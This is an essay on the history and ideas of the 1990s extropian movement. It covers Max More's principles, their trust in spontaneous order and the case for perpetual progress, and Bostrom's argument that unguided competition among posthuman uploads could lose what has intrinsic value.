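# Extropian trust in spontaneous order and the case for steering posthuman evolution

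## Who were the extropians and what was in dispute?

The extropians were a loose group of technological optimists, mostly libertarians and many based in California, who from the late 1980s wanted to use science to take people beyond the limits of human biology. They were the first organised branch of transhumanism, the broader view that humans can and should extend their lifespans, intelligence and other abilities far past what nature provides. The philosopher Max More wrote the group's defining principles, and the Extropy Institute, which he led, published them. For most of the 1990s these principles included a trust in spontaneous order, which arises when many agents or parts follow rules without anyone designing the result, as prices do in a market. Extropians expected spontaneous order, given freedom and better minds, to keep producing progress. Other transhumanists, above all the philosopher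 Nick Bostrom, came to think that free competition among such minds could just as well lead to a future with nothing of value in it, and that only coordinated control of evolution would rule this out.

### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity. There he met a fellow enthusiast who wrote as T.O. Morrow, according to *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's (1995) cover story for the British newspaper The Observer. This was Tom W. Bell, later a law professor. In the late summer of 1988 the two published the first issue of a magazine, Extropy. Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, put the print run at just 50 copies. Bell had coined the title word that January while reading about entropy and information. He later explained,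 in a post on the movement's history (T0Morrow, 1997), that he wanted a general word for a movement towards greater information, and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning.

The Extropy Institute followed, though accounts of when differ. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, gave 1992, while a former director of the Institute, writing in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, gave 1990. The earlier date fits better with More's (2013) recollection in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the Institute created the movement's email list in 1991. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* lists a first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in spring 1994, with the roboticist Hans Moravec as keynote speaker, and others in 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, and Eric Drexler,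 who had made nanotechnology famous, gave the keynotes in 1995 and 1997.

The extropian movement was tiny by most measures. McClellan reported that in March 1995 it had about 360 paid-up members, that another 500 people read the extropians list, and that the Institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment. The magazine had several thousand subscribers, by Goertzel's account, before it moved to the web in 1997. The main meeting place was the list, where subscribers posted long arguments every night. Bostrom later described the quality of the posts as varied, "putting it mildly", but judged the best of them to be, in some respects, far ahead of anything in books or journals.

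Several regulars became well known for other things. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, had been on the list since August 1991. Robin Hanson, later a professor of economics, proposed markets in which people would bet on ideas, and worked out what might happen to an economy once human minds could run on computers. McClellan considered him the movement's chief thinker. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, who had left the Soviet Union illegally and regarded government as almost entirely evil, designed software that recommended things to people based on other people's ratings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger members, wanted to write a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself smarter by rewriting its own code. In a 1999 post titled *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky asked the others how to found an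 institute. The following year, Goertzel reported that discussions on Yudkowsky's own mailing list had led to one.

Bostrom belonged to the same circle. More thanked him for comments on drafts of the 1998 principles, and he sat on a panel at the 1999 conference, though he was there to represent another organisation, the World Transhumanist Association. He and the British utilitarian David Pearce had founded it in early 1998 for transhumanists of all political views and for work that academics could take seriously. Bostrom therefore objected to spontaneous order as someone who shared the extropians' hopes for technology and knew their arguments at first hand.

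The extropians' politics set them apart from other transhumanists. Goertzel thought the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, and he proposed "libertarian transhumanism" as a fair name for the whole creed. Goertzel disliked these politics, but More's own retrospective makes a similar, milder claim that many and perhaps most transhumanists held broadly libertarian views from the late 1980s through the 1990s.

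### The principles, version by version

More published the first version of the principles in 1990 and kept revising them. The versions differ, though both critics and admirers tend to quote them as if they were one document. The earliest did not mention spontaneous order. In 1996 Hal Finney wrote in the thread *Re: The Extropian Principles* that he had reread old posts and found a principle called Cooperative Diversity in its place, which he took to express a similar idea.

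More (1996) posted version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* to the list so that newer subscribers could read it. This version has five principles, whose initials spell BEST DO IT SO. More (1998), in a reply about the next draft, was sorry to lose the acronym. Version 3.0, completed in autumn 1998, has seven principles.

| Version 2.6 (January 1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
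| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | More intelligence and longer life, with no final limit to either |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Improving one's own mind, body and character |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Hope that moves people to act, as opposed to faith that things will turn out well |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Technology as the means of getting past biological limits |
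| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | In 1996, decentralised and voluntary coordination, with the free market as its model; in 1998, freedom to speak, criticise and experiment under the rule of law |
| (none) | Self-Direction | Independent thinking and personal responsibility |
| (none) | Rational Thinking | Reason and criticism in place of dogma |

"Perpetual progress" and "spontaneous order" never appeared together as principles in either version, though later writers often join them in one phrase. More dropped spontaneous order in the same revision that introduced perpetual progress. He had been uneasy about spontaneous order for some time. In August 1996 More, in the thread on the principles, announced that Self-Ownership would replace it, but it was still in the 1998 drafts. In October 1998 More, in a reply to a subscriber, wrote that he had decided to drop it, along with "any talk of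 markets as fundamental", and was working on a principle called Open Society instead. Within weeks More (1998), in *Extropian Principles 3.0*, told the list that he had made the replacement. Bostrom read the change as a step away from libertarianism.

The belief in unending progress was already there in 1996 under the name Boundless Expansion, whose one-sentence definition is almost the same as that of Perpetual Progress, down to the phrase "perpetually overcoming constraints on our progress and possibilities". Trust in spontaneous order also remained after it lost its own heading. More (1998), in version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles*, still objected that authoritarian control stifles the "spontaneous ordering of autonomous persons", and he still wanted better ideas to emerge by mutation and selection. But he gave up the claim that one economic system embodies the principle. In 1996 he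 had written that the free market does so, and that society was evolving away from democracy, among other things, towards a network of autonomous agents whose plans the economy would coordinate. Two years later he allowed that people could pursue extropian goals under many kinds of social order, as long as these were not theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian. An objection to pure free markets therefore applies more directly to the extropians of the mid-1990s than to the later More, while an objection to unguided evolution as such applies to both.

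That second objection applied because More used "spontaneous order" so broadly. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991, reprinted 2023), an essay for the magazine, he looked for what self-organising systems in economics, biology and cosmology have in common. The 1996 principles used the term for biological evolution, ecosystems and the working of the brain as well as for the market. When a newcomer to the list remarked that extropians seemed to use it mostly for society, Sandberg (1996) agreed that this was the application that interested most of them, but insisted that the idea also bore on medicine and artificial intelligence. If markets and evolution are cases of the same process, good results in one support trust in the other, and showing that evolution can go badly wrong raises a question about markets too.

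### Posthumans, uploads and selection

A posthuman is a descendant or successor of humans whose abilities go far beyond human limits. In 2013 More described posthumans as free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, with much greater powers of thought and the ability to choose the form of their bodies. Someone who is four hundred years old, does not age, and can hold the contents of a library in mind at once would be posthuman, while someone who wears glasses or takes a pill to stay alert is still plainly human. The definition does not require a biological body, and extropians gave much thought to living without one.

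An upload is a mind that runs as software. In the procedure Bostrom described, technicians would first scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by cutting it into thin slices and photographing each under a microscope. From the scan they would reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with computational models of the different types of neuron. They would then run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, the person's memory and character would continue in the machine, and the upload could control a robot body or live in a virtual world. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. For the present argument, the important fact about uploads is that software can be copied. One of the extropians whom McClellan met in Los Angeles looked forward to having several bodies and several copies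 of himself. An employer might instead use copying to get more workers, since a company that found one excellent engineer among the uploads could run a thousand copies of her within hours.

Copying brings in selection, the process by which types that multiply or gain resources faster come to make up more of the whole. It needs no violence and no ill will. Suppose that two types of upload start out with a thousand copies each. The first type doubles every year, and the second, which spends part of its income on music and holidays, grows by half every year. After $t$ years the second type's share of the population is

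$$\frac{1}{1 + (2/1.5)^t}$$

which begins at one half, falls to about 5 per cent after ten years and to about 0.3 per cent after twenty. In absolute numbers the music lovers have done splendidly, with more than fifty times as many copies after the first decade as at the start. They have nevertheless almost vanished from the population as a whole, and if the two types compete for a fixed stock of computers or energy, they may soon have trouble keeping what they have.

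How fast a type of agent spreads depends on its environment as well as its traits. Biologists and economists call the relation between traits and rate of spread in a given environment the fitness function. Where customers pay by the hour, an upload that rests one day in seven would lose a seventh of its income and have less to spend on copies than a rival that never stops. Where customers pay for original ideas, and rested minds have more of them, the same habit could make it spread faster. People can therefore change the direction of evolution without altering any individual mind, for instance by using a tax or a law to change which traits help a type spread.

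Intrinsic value is the worth a thing has for its own sake, apart from its usefulness for getting something else. A visit to the dentist is worth making only because it helps keep teeth healthy, but most people think an evening of music with friends is good even if nothing further comes of it. The music may also help the players make allies or find partners, and while it does, a fitness function can favour it. But selection responds only to this usefulness. If an easier way of making allies turned up, the music would take up time and energy without improving fitness, though an evening of it would be worth as much as before.

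### The dispute

The extropians expected free competition among enhanced minds to keep producing progress. More argued that no planner could know as much as the participants in a market collectively know, and the long development from mindless matter to brains and then to science encouraged him to expect further progress. Bostrom and others replied that competition favours whatever spreads, whether or not it is worth having. Minds that gave up leisure, art or even consciousness to work harder and copy themselves faster might displace the minds that kept them, without anyone having chosen this. Both sides wanted a posthuman future, and More rejected passive faith in progress and believed as firmly as Bostrom that people would have to work for a good one. They disagreed about whether the traits that help a type spread among posthumans would continue to overlap with the things that have intrinsic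 value. If they stopped overlapping, the obvious remedy would be to change the fitness function for everyone at once, which would require the kind of central authority the extropians had organised to oppose.

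## Why did extropians trust spontaneous order?

The extropians opposed central authority mainly because of an argument about knowledge. Max More took it from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek and extended it from the economy to the whole transhuman future, most fully in his 1991 essay *Order Without Orderers*. Transhumanists meant to remake the human condition with powerful technologies, so More thought they had to consider what should constrain them, and he proposed spontaneous order as one constraint.

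1. Some very complex orders, among them languages, living things and markets, arose without a designer.
2. A designed order can be only as complex as its designers can understand and control. An undesigned one has no such limit.
3. An economy runs on more knowledge than any planner could collect. Market prices put that knowledge to use without anyone collecting it.
4. Prices can do this only where people respect one another's property, starting with each person's ownership of herself.
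5. Governments that cannot plan an industry cannot plan the development of posthumans either, so individuals should direct their own development under the same rules.

Free-market economists had argued for most of this before. The extension from industry to posthumans was the transhumanist part.

### Orders that nobody designed

More starts from a distinction that Hayek drew with two Greek words. *Taxis* is an arrangement that someone made, and *kosmos* is an order that grew. Cars, paintings and computer programs are arrangements. A language is an order that grew, since millions of speakers produced its grammar without meaning to. Many things are mixtures. A company's founders draw up its legal structure and goals, but much of how the company runs emerges over the years.

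Max More thought that people overlook undesigned orders because such orders are often too complex to take in, and because they consist of relations, which nobody can see without a theory. English, for example, remains the same language after all its speakers have died and others have replaced them. People who complain about the chaos of the market conclude that it has no order because they can find nobody in charge. Undesigned orders are also harder to recognise because, unlike a car, which is for driving, they have no purpose. People in a market can still pursue any number of purposes of their own, and More did not think markets were any less useful for lacking one.

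More used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how rules can produce order without a designer. The game is played out on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Nothing in these rules specifies movement, yet small patterns soon move across the grid, and some larger ones emit a steady stream of these moving patterns. But the outcome depends heavily on the particular rules. If a cell needed four neighbours to come on, no pattern could spread beyond the rectangle it started in.

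### What a planner cannot know

A planner who wants to run an economy by giving orders must first find out what everyone can do and what everyone wants. Some people will refuse to tell her. Others will be unable to, because much of what makes a producer good is tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to put it into words. A baker, for example, may know by touch when the dough is ready but be unable to explain how to tell. Even if the planner got all the information, she would still have to coordinate the plans of billions of people, and Max More thought no amount of computing power would be enough for that. The information would also be out of date. He pointed out that governments revise their published figures for output, employment and the money supply, often by a lot, and that by then the economy has changed.

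Prices avoid these difficulties. If a mine floods and a metal used in batteries becomes scarce, the metal's price rises. A toy maker who can use something cheaper switches, while a pacemaker maker who needs the metal pays more. Neither needs to know about the flood. Prices also reflect tacit knowledge, since a good baker can sell better bread for less without explaining how she does it. In version 2.6 of the principles, More later wrote that price signals "embody more information than any person or organization could ever gather".

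This is a strong argument against planning production in detail, which few economists wanted to defend in 1991 as the Soviet economy collapsed, but a weaker one against general rules. A government can tax a pollutant without knowing how each factory will cut its emissions, because the tax works through prices and leaves the details to the people who know them. More himself thought that a market depends on general rules, which for him were private property rights. In his view, everyone owns herself, and all other property rights extend from that. Force, he thought, is legitimate only against those who violate these rights, and their main duty afterwards is to repair the damage. He thought a market could survive a fair amount of theft and interference, but that too much, especially interference with money, would bring disorder.

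Where markets visibly failed, More usually proposed extending private property. Polluters, for instance, harm people who never agreed to it. More told The Observer (1995) that this happens because nobody owns the oceans and the air, so "anybody can pollute them without having to pay for it". He wanted to make both private property.

In 1996, More wrote that no group of experts could understand and control the complexity of an economy and society. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, kept the sentence but specified a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". If everyone becomes more intelligent together, the planners gain no advantage, because the society they have to understand becomes more complex at the same rate. But the revised sentence no longer covers a planner who is much more intelligent than everyone else.

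### From the economy to the posthuman future

H.G. Wells had imagined scientific experts planning a better world from the centre. More believed that decades of failed planning had discredited this vision. He wanted individuals to experiment on themselves instead, under the single rule that nobody may interfere with anyone else's development, and he therefore called for an end to laws restricting experiments with transforming technologies. He thought abolishing the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines Americans may buy, would be a good start, and that extropian lawyers should look into a constitutional right to modify oneself. He expected that people who tried different paths would make different discoveries, and that a free society would give them reasons to share what they found.

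People can plausibly learn from each other's experiments with drugs and implants, since they can compare results and stop buying what fails. Changes to the mind are harder to learn from. An investor who loses money knows it, but someone who has removed her own capacity for regret may sincerely report that the operation went well, and others who rely on her report will learn the wrong thing.

More applied the same principle to children. He expected parents to choose their children's genes to prevent defects and improve health, abilities and emotional stability, and he thought governments should have no say in it. This fits awkwardly with his premise that every person owns herself, because parents would shape a designed child before she could consent. More did not explain why the parents' freedom should decide the question. He also foresaw that governments worried about overcrowding might make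 people choose between having a child and receiving treatments for ageing. He preferred to make parents bear the social costs of their children, starting by ending the tax subsidies for education and the welfare benefits that he thought encouraged large families.

He did not expect population to be much of a problem, because birth rates fall as countries develop. But the 1991 essay also predicts that people will move their minds into new hardware, and it does not address the possibility that they might then make copies. The tendency of rich parents to have two children is weak evidence of how many copies an upload will make. Robin Hanson's article on that subject, *If Uploads Come First*, appeared in Extropy six issues later, according to the list of contents in Reboil's *Extropy*.

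Space settlement would give people room to try out whole societies. More borrowed from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose "framework for utopia" is a world of many communities that people may join or leave as they like. Some habitats would attract people who shared a political view or a religion, and others would attract people who wanted a particular kind of body. Extropians might spend a few centuries building one of their own, which More called "Extropolis". But he expected bodies to change slowly. Most people would want stronger muscles, synthetic organs and reinforced skulls inside a recognisably human shape, and exotic forms would appear later, in distant habitats, as cultures got used to the idea. He imagined posthumans branching out in many directions, with the new forms living alongside the old.

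### Longer lives and repeated games

More also had a reason to expect people to behave better in this future. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had run tournaments in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or cheat. With the usual scores, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim nothing. In a single round, cheating always scores higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Over many rounds, the most successful program was Tit for Tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. When Axelrod let successful programs multiply, Tit for Tat spread through the population.

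The result depends on how likely the players are to meet again. Call that probability $w$. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates can expect

$$3 + 3w + 3w^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-w}$$

points, and a player who always cheats can expect

$$5 + \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

Steady cooperation earns more points than steady cheating when $w$ is above one half. A player who cheats in every other round can expect $5/(1-w^2)$ points, and cooperation earns more than that only when $w$ is above two thirds, which means an average of more than three dealings. At $w = 0.9$, steady cooperation earns 30 points and steady cheating earns 14. At $w = 0.25$, cooperation earns 4 points and cheating about 5.3, so selection among the programs would favour cheats.

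Axelrod advised people to "enlarge the shadow of the future", and More thought that abolishing natural death would enlarge it enormously, because people who expected to live for centuries would have to face the long-term consequences of a fraud or a war. Computer networks would also help by letting anyone look up a stranger's record. A swindler could no longer escape by moving to another town, and boycotts might become a common punishment.

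Long life favours cooperation among people who keep dealing with each other, but More also hoped that they would scatter among habitats across space, and settlers who leave for good have little shared future with those who stay. Their reputations could follow them if the records were honest and their new neighbours cared. The argument also depends on the victim of a cheat surviving to retaliate. If one betrayal can destroy the victim, the two never deal with each other again, and a longer life only gives the cheat more time to benefit.

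### Law and computing without a centre

If a market needs property rights, someone has to enforce them, and in 1991 More declined to say whether that required a state. He referred readers to Tom W. Bell and the economist David Friedman, who both thought it did not. Bell's article *Privately Produced Law* appeared in the same issue of the magazine, and Friedman had argued in *The Machinery of Freedom* that no agency needs a monopoly on force. In Friedman's scheme, people would buy protection from competing firms. Because fighting is expensive, the firms would agree in advance on private courts to settle disputes between their customers. Extropians called the general idea polycentric law, meaning law from many centres. According to an Extropy Institute explanation that More quoted in 2004, polycentric law "turns law-making itself into a market function".

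Private law, in which competing firms uphold property rights, would fill a gap in the argument. If only a state can uphold those rights, the spontaneous order that extropians admired most depends on a designed and coercive one. Under private law, no designer would be needed at any level.

By 1996 More had dropped his caution. In version 2.6 of the principles, he wrote that society was evolving past democracy to "a polycentric system of distributed power". He offered no evidence for this prediction, and recent events hardly supported it, since dozens of countries had just exchanged authoritarian rule for democracy. The 1991 argument that planners lack knowledge does not support it either, because an inefficient arrangement can last for a very long time.

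The obvious danger of private law is that one protection firm might grow into a state. Ben Goertzel raised a broader version of this worry on the extropians list in July 1996, in a message that Kurt Rongey quoted. He wrote that free markets do not seem to stay free, because they drift towards monopoly or domination by a few large firms, as the software market had under Microsoft. He wanted an overall structure to keep both governments and corporations from becoming repressive. More replied that Microsoft still faced tough competition from Netscape, Sun and others, which had just pushed it to open one of its technical standards, and he asked whether software would improve if a government agency decided who could sell what. This was a reasonable defence of the software market, but it is a weaker defence of private law, because a dominant protection firm has armed employees and can use them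 to keep competitors out.

More also found support in computing. In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler had proposed "agoric open systems", named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs trade with each other for the use of the machine. A program that needs fast memory bids for it, pays more at busy times, and uses cheaper disk space when memory is too expensive. Each program owns its data and methods, meaning that no other program can alter them, so a programmer can hire it without understanding how it works inside. Miller and Drexler thought that markets might also help artificial neural networks learn, by paying each component according to its contribution to a success. More compared the brain itself to an economy of specialised parts with nobody in charge, and he thought this work suggested that market principles would apply to minds of any kind. McClellan (1995), in *Up,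 up and away*, quoted him as saying that research on self-organising systems pointed to the need for "a system without people in the middle".

Agoric computing does show that prices can coordinate traders that aren't human. But the undesigned market inside the machine depends on the system's designer having made it impossible for one program to reach into another and steal. Human property rights, by contrast, hold only as long as enough people uphold them.

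### A market has rules against theft

More treated the market and biological evolution as examples of the same process, which is the weakest step in his argument. He compared religious believers, who he said cannot see how life could have arisen without a creator, to socialists, who cannot see how an economy could work without a planner. He thought both underestimate spontaneous order, and suggested that this might explain why so many extropians were both atheists and free marketeers. The parallel is fair as an account of how complexity can arise, but it does not show that the results are equally good in both cases.

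In More's essay, the rules of a market are property rights, while the rules of evolution are the laws of physics and the workings of genes. A cuckoo that lays her egg in a reed warbler's nest gets the warbler to raise her chick for weeks and gives nothing in return. Natural selection has made cuckoos very good at this, but in a market it would be fraud. Property rights rule out such ways of getting ahead and leave mainly those that others agree to, which is why More could say that people prosper in a market by supplying what others want. Both sides of a voluntary exchange expect to gain from it, or they would not make it. Evolution does not require such consent.

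Subscribers to the extropians list came close to this problem in the summer of 1996, when they discussed governments. Goertzel asked whether the state was also a spontaneous order, since nobody had imposed it from outside and it had emerged "just like thought patterns in a neural network". Tim Freeman answered that spontaneous order means repeated competition, which tends to produce results that are "good" in some sense, and that states do not face enough of it. Few Americans have seriously thought of moving to another country, so the United States does not have to compete for them. Freeman compared states to DOS, the old Microsoft operating system that survived because everyone already had it.

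Complex systems tend to settle into stable patterns, which mathematicians call attractors. Goertzel saw no reason why the patterns that societies fall into most easily should be the good ones. He argued that some might be "persistent but bad", like an individual's delusions, and that people would have to guide themselves collectively towards better ones. More replied that markets may not choose the best result but do better than any other known system. He also saw no way to determine what a good result is except through the free choices of individuals who make contracts with one another.

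That reply defends markets but not evolution. If free contracts are the only test of a good result, no product of natural selection has ever passed, because genes and cuckoos do not make contracts. Under that test, More could still admire what evolution had produced, but he could no longer cite markets as evidence that evolution tends to produce good things.

More argued that governments may result from spontaneous order without being examples of it. He wrote that the term would mean nothing unless it covered only certain processes, and that he could not say what rules governed the brutality, accident and false belief that had produced powerful governments. Peter McCluskey, another subscriber, replied by asking what rules govern the evolution of wings. He saw no reason to expect clear or simple rules beyond the principle that things which reproduce tend to become dominant. He also suggested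 that the Food and Drug Administration might be a spontaneous order, if members of Congress had created it by reacting thoughtlessly to headlines about deaths from bad drugs.

To exclude governments, More needed a strict definition on which a spontaneous order must have rules like those of property, but evolution would fail that test too. His 1991 essay had used a looser standard, on which the laws of physics count as rules, and so do the workings of human psychology, which he had named as the rules by which ideas spread. Conquest obeys both, so this standard would not exclude governments. James Daugherty (1996) argued in *Spontaneous Order* that every real government is a spontaneous order. He included even the Soviet Union, which he said had been, for all its plans, a web of corruption and extortion that nobody designed. On that view, the term covers nearly everything that happens in a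 society, so calling something a spontaneous order gives no reason to prefer it.

More never claimed that undesigned orders are always better. His essay gives the example of writing a paper, which the author has to organise. In August 1996 he repeated that designed orders have a major place, that some spontaneous orders are bad by extropian standards, and that which kind suits which situation was an open and fascinating question. He preferred undesigned order for whole economies and societies, with planned organisations such as companies inside them.

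A spontaneous order's lack of purpose matters more than Max More allowed. A market serves the purposes of whoever takes part in it. If the participants change, so do the purposes, and nothing in the market itself preserves the earlier ones. More came close to seeing why this might matter in a note on "contelligence", a word that combines consciousness and intelligence. He used it because the two may not always go together. By intelligence he meant the ability to perform a range of tasks, which a mind might have without being aware of anything. He wrote that people who want to upload themselves will therefore want to make sure that they will still be conscious afterwards. He treated this as something for each person to check before uploading. He did not ask whether uploads without consciousness would find more work if they could do the same tasks for less money.

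### Why Open Society took its place

On 19 August 1996, as that debate was ending, More wrote that he had been thinking of dropping spontaneous order from the principles for well over a year. He said that most people could not understand the term without a good deal of theory, and that it might suggest extropians liked all spontaneous orders and their results. Sarah Marr had made the second point five days earlier, when she asked why the principles used the phrase for a "blanket 'good thing'" if some spontaneous orders did not fit the extropian ideal. Even Hanson, an economist, had written in July that he had trouble seeing why the idea was so central. Eric Watt Forste warned that people who came across spontaneous order in several sciences had tied it to their own conception of the good, and that idolatry was always a danger.

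Yet the principle survived in the draft that More sent to the list two years later, with a firmer commitment to markets. Dan Fabulich, a subscriber who thought capitalism "a great idea", objected that extropians should keep spontaneous order as a principle but leave out capitalism, because something better might turn up. More at first resisted because support for markets was one of the things that distinguished extropians from other transhumanists. Fabulich answered that the market was one technology among others, and that extropians should no more have to believe in it than in any particular gadget. Two days later More broadened his definition of a market to meet the objection. He said that a market need not use money, banks or corporations, and that a moneyless system could easily be one as long as it was not centralised and coercive.

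A month later, More gave way. Another subscriber, J. Maxwell Legg, had been promoting a system in which computer networks would allocate goods without money. On 11 October 1998 More wrote that he still considered markets the best arrangement for the time being and probably for quite a while, but that he did not want to make them an essential part of the principles. He said that Legg's system would be perfectly compatible with the principles if it could be made to work, but that "Stalinist transhumanism" would not. More gave no reason for the change when he announced the finished replacement on 21 October, but five days later he confirmed that he had partly meant to leave room for decentralised systems without prices.

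More changed the principle to make it clearer and to allow for more kinds of economy. In explaining the change, he did not mention that unguided competition might have terrible results. He kept the argument about planners and their knowledge almost intact, but dropped the list that had put biological evolution, ecosystems and the brain beside the market. In its place, he wrote that better ideas should emerge through "creation, mutation, and critical selection". Critical selection requires people to examine ideas and reject the bad ones. Natural selection involves no such judgment, and it removes organisms along with their traits.

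Some extropians were unhappy that More, the founder, no longer defined them as libertarian transhumanists. In December Dick Gray wrote to the list of his "surprise and chagrin" at the change. More (1998) answered that he would feel silly excluding someone who thought that only government action could at present solve some genuine problem affecting nearly everyone. He also asked whether democracy might be essential for keeping a society open, and whether people could improve it. Less than three years earlier, he had listed democracy among the things humanity was leaving behind. By 2004 the Extropy Institute explanation that More quoted called democracy "one important way of implementing the principle of Open Society", and polycentric law had become something that some extropians would like to try.

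## Did past progress justify extropian optimism?

The argument about what planners cannot know gives a reason to leave the future to free individuals, but it does not show that the future they make will be good. The extropians relied on optimism for that conclusion. Their optimism had two parts, which More's writings often do not distinguish. One was advice to expect success and act accordingly, because people who do so tend to do better. The other was a forecast that progress would continue. Evidence for the advice does little to support the forecast, and Bostrom's criticism applies only to the forecast.

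### An attitude and a forecast

More described the attitude in *Dynamic Optimism*, an essay in the eighth issue of Extropy. In *PHIL/PSYCH*, More (1997) told the list that he had since rewritten it completely and that the new version was "not so drily philosophical". It begins at Oxford in the mid-1980s, among students who always seemed to be protesting against something and who, he thought, had made protest a way of life. More contrasted this with dynamic optimism, an attitude that "creates conditions for success by focusing and acting on possibilities and opportunities". He listed twelve characteristics of people who have it, such as questioning limits, trying new methods and not complaining.

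His evidence came mostly from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who had tested applicants for sales jobs at the insurer Met Life. The company hired 129 people who had failed its usual test but scored high on optimism. In their first year they outsold the pessimists among the regular recruits by 21 per cent, and in their second by 57 per cent.

More knew that this was not evidence about the future of the world. He wrote that expecting life to get better is "a purely factual belief", while optimism also involves a commitment to certain ways of thinking and behaving. The sales figures support the commitment. A salesman who expects to succeed will probably make more calls, and if one customer turns him down he can try the next. More also quoted Thomas Watson of IBM, who said that the way to succeed is to double your failure rate. That is sensible advice for selling insurance but terrible advice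 when the first failure would rule out another try.

"Screw dynamic optimism," Yudkowsky wrote to the list in January 1999. He argued that the future was a minefield, not a playground, because people always found military uses for new technologies and wiping out human life kept getting easier. More (1999), in *Dynamic optimism*, correctly replied that the principle had never implied a future without dangers. A few months earlier, More had proposed renaming it Practical Optimism, partly because the new name suggested an optimism that was "critical rather than mindless".

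However, the principles also contained the forecast. In version 2.6, More rejected passive faith in progress and named "Dr. Pangloss" as an example of it. Pangloss is the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists, through disaster after disaster, that all is for the best. But in the same section More noted that science was accelerating, living standards were rising and moral practices were evolving, and on that basis he wrote that "we project continuing progress". He ended the section by urging extropians to "advance the wave of evolutionary progress".

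In version 3.0, under Perpetual Progress, More repeated his account of the long development from mindless matter to brains and science. He added that continual improvement would involve economic growth, that cultures should experiment and evolve, and that extropians should keep whatever works while avoiding both "complacence and recklessness".

He also made the forecast a little more cautious. He changed "we project" to "we project and encourage", and in *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) he weakened it again to "we can project and encourage". In 1996 he wrote that longer lives "will foster" wisdom, but in 1998 only that they "may foster" it. He removed the reference to Dr. Pangloss but kept the same grounds for the forecast.

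### What a record of success can show

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) used the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that past success gives good grounds for expecting biological, cultural and technological evolution to keep leading in desirable directions. He accepted that there had been progress, since unconscious life had given rise to minds and language, and the past few hundred years had brought enormous gains in lifespan, productivity and knowledge. But he doubted that anyone could infer much from this progress, first because the past success might have been luck.

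Suppose that life arose on a million planets and died out on 99.9 per cent of them before observers evolved. Observers on the remaining thousand planets would all look back on an unbroken line of success from simple replicators to themselves. If observers had instead evolved on 90 per cent of the planets, those on all 900,000 would look back on the same kind of history.

A visitor who landed on one of the million planets at random and found thinking creatures there would learn a lot, since this is 900 times as likely if evolution is kind as if it is harsh. The creatures themselves learn nothing of the sort. They could not have found themselves on a planet where life had failed, so they were certain to see a record of success either way:

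$$\frac{P(\text{kind} \mid \text{record})}{P(\text{harsh} \mid \text{record})} = \frac{1}{1} \times \frac{P(\text{kind})}{P(\text{harsh})}$$

They should end up with the same odds they started with. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect, because it arises when the only observers who can see the evidence are those whose existence depends on what it shows.

The argument works only if the universe is large. If life had arisen on only ten planets, the harsh hypothesis would give about a 1 per cent chance that any thinking species existed, so the existence of even one would count heavily against it. Some philosophers also reject the reasoning because they think people should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers, which would bring back the factor of 900. Bostrom had argued against this rule in earlier work, partly because it would let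 a philosopher become almost certain, by reasoning alone, that the universe contains an enormous number of people.

Bostrom allowed that a closer look at evolutionary history might get around the selection effect, and he referred readers to work by Hanson, among others. Eyes, for example, evolved many times in lineages that never produced intelligent observers. Human existence did not guarantee this, so it is evidence that eyes evolve easily. Human-like language, as far as anyone knows, evolved only once on Earth, so there is no similar evidence that it evolves easily. More's history of life does not distinguish between such cases. It follows only the lineage that led to humans, where the selection effect is strongest.

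### Was More a Panglossian?

Bostrom did not name the extropians as holders of the Panglossian view, and More had disowned Pangloss in print eight years earlier. But they used the name for different faults. More used it for waiting passively for God, the state or extraterrestrials to deliver progress. Bostrom used it for drawing too much confidence from the past, a mistake that people who work hard for progress can also make.

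More also denied that progress was inevitable. The sociologist Hughes (2010), in *Problems of Transhumanism*, quoted him as saying in 2002 that a posthuman future would take "vast amounts of hard work" and some luck, and that a few people might destroy the human race first, perhaps with biological weapons. Hughes concluded that More saw perpetual progress as a goal to work towards, though many other extropians saw it as "an unstoppable train". More was therefore not a fatalist, but he could still hold the Panglossian view, which requires only that the past provide good grounds for confidence, and he plainly thought that it did. In his essay on optimism, he even recommended making a habit of inferring future success from success so far. He wrote that an optimist whose exercise routine is going well can take it as a sign that she will overcome her money troubles too.

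The label also fits More badly because he did not much admire natural selection. In Metanexus' *H+*, he described the human body as a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering, the product of a blind watchmaker, and he wanted people to improve on it. He trusted the choices of people who understood what they were changing, and cited evolution's past achievements mainly as a beginning. Bostrom's objection therefore weakens More's account of the distant past but not his main reason for hope, which was what people had done since they took over from evolution.

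### Progress with known causes

The best extropian reply is that the selection effect hides only failures that would have left nobody to notice them. If wages had never risen after 1700 and nobody had discovered vaccines, there would still have been people to notice. Economic and scientific progress could therefore have visibly failed, and the fact that it didn't is evidence for extropian optimism.

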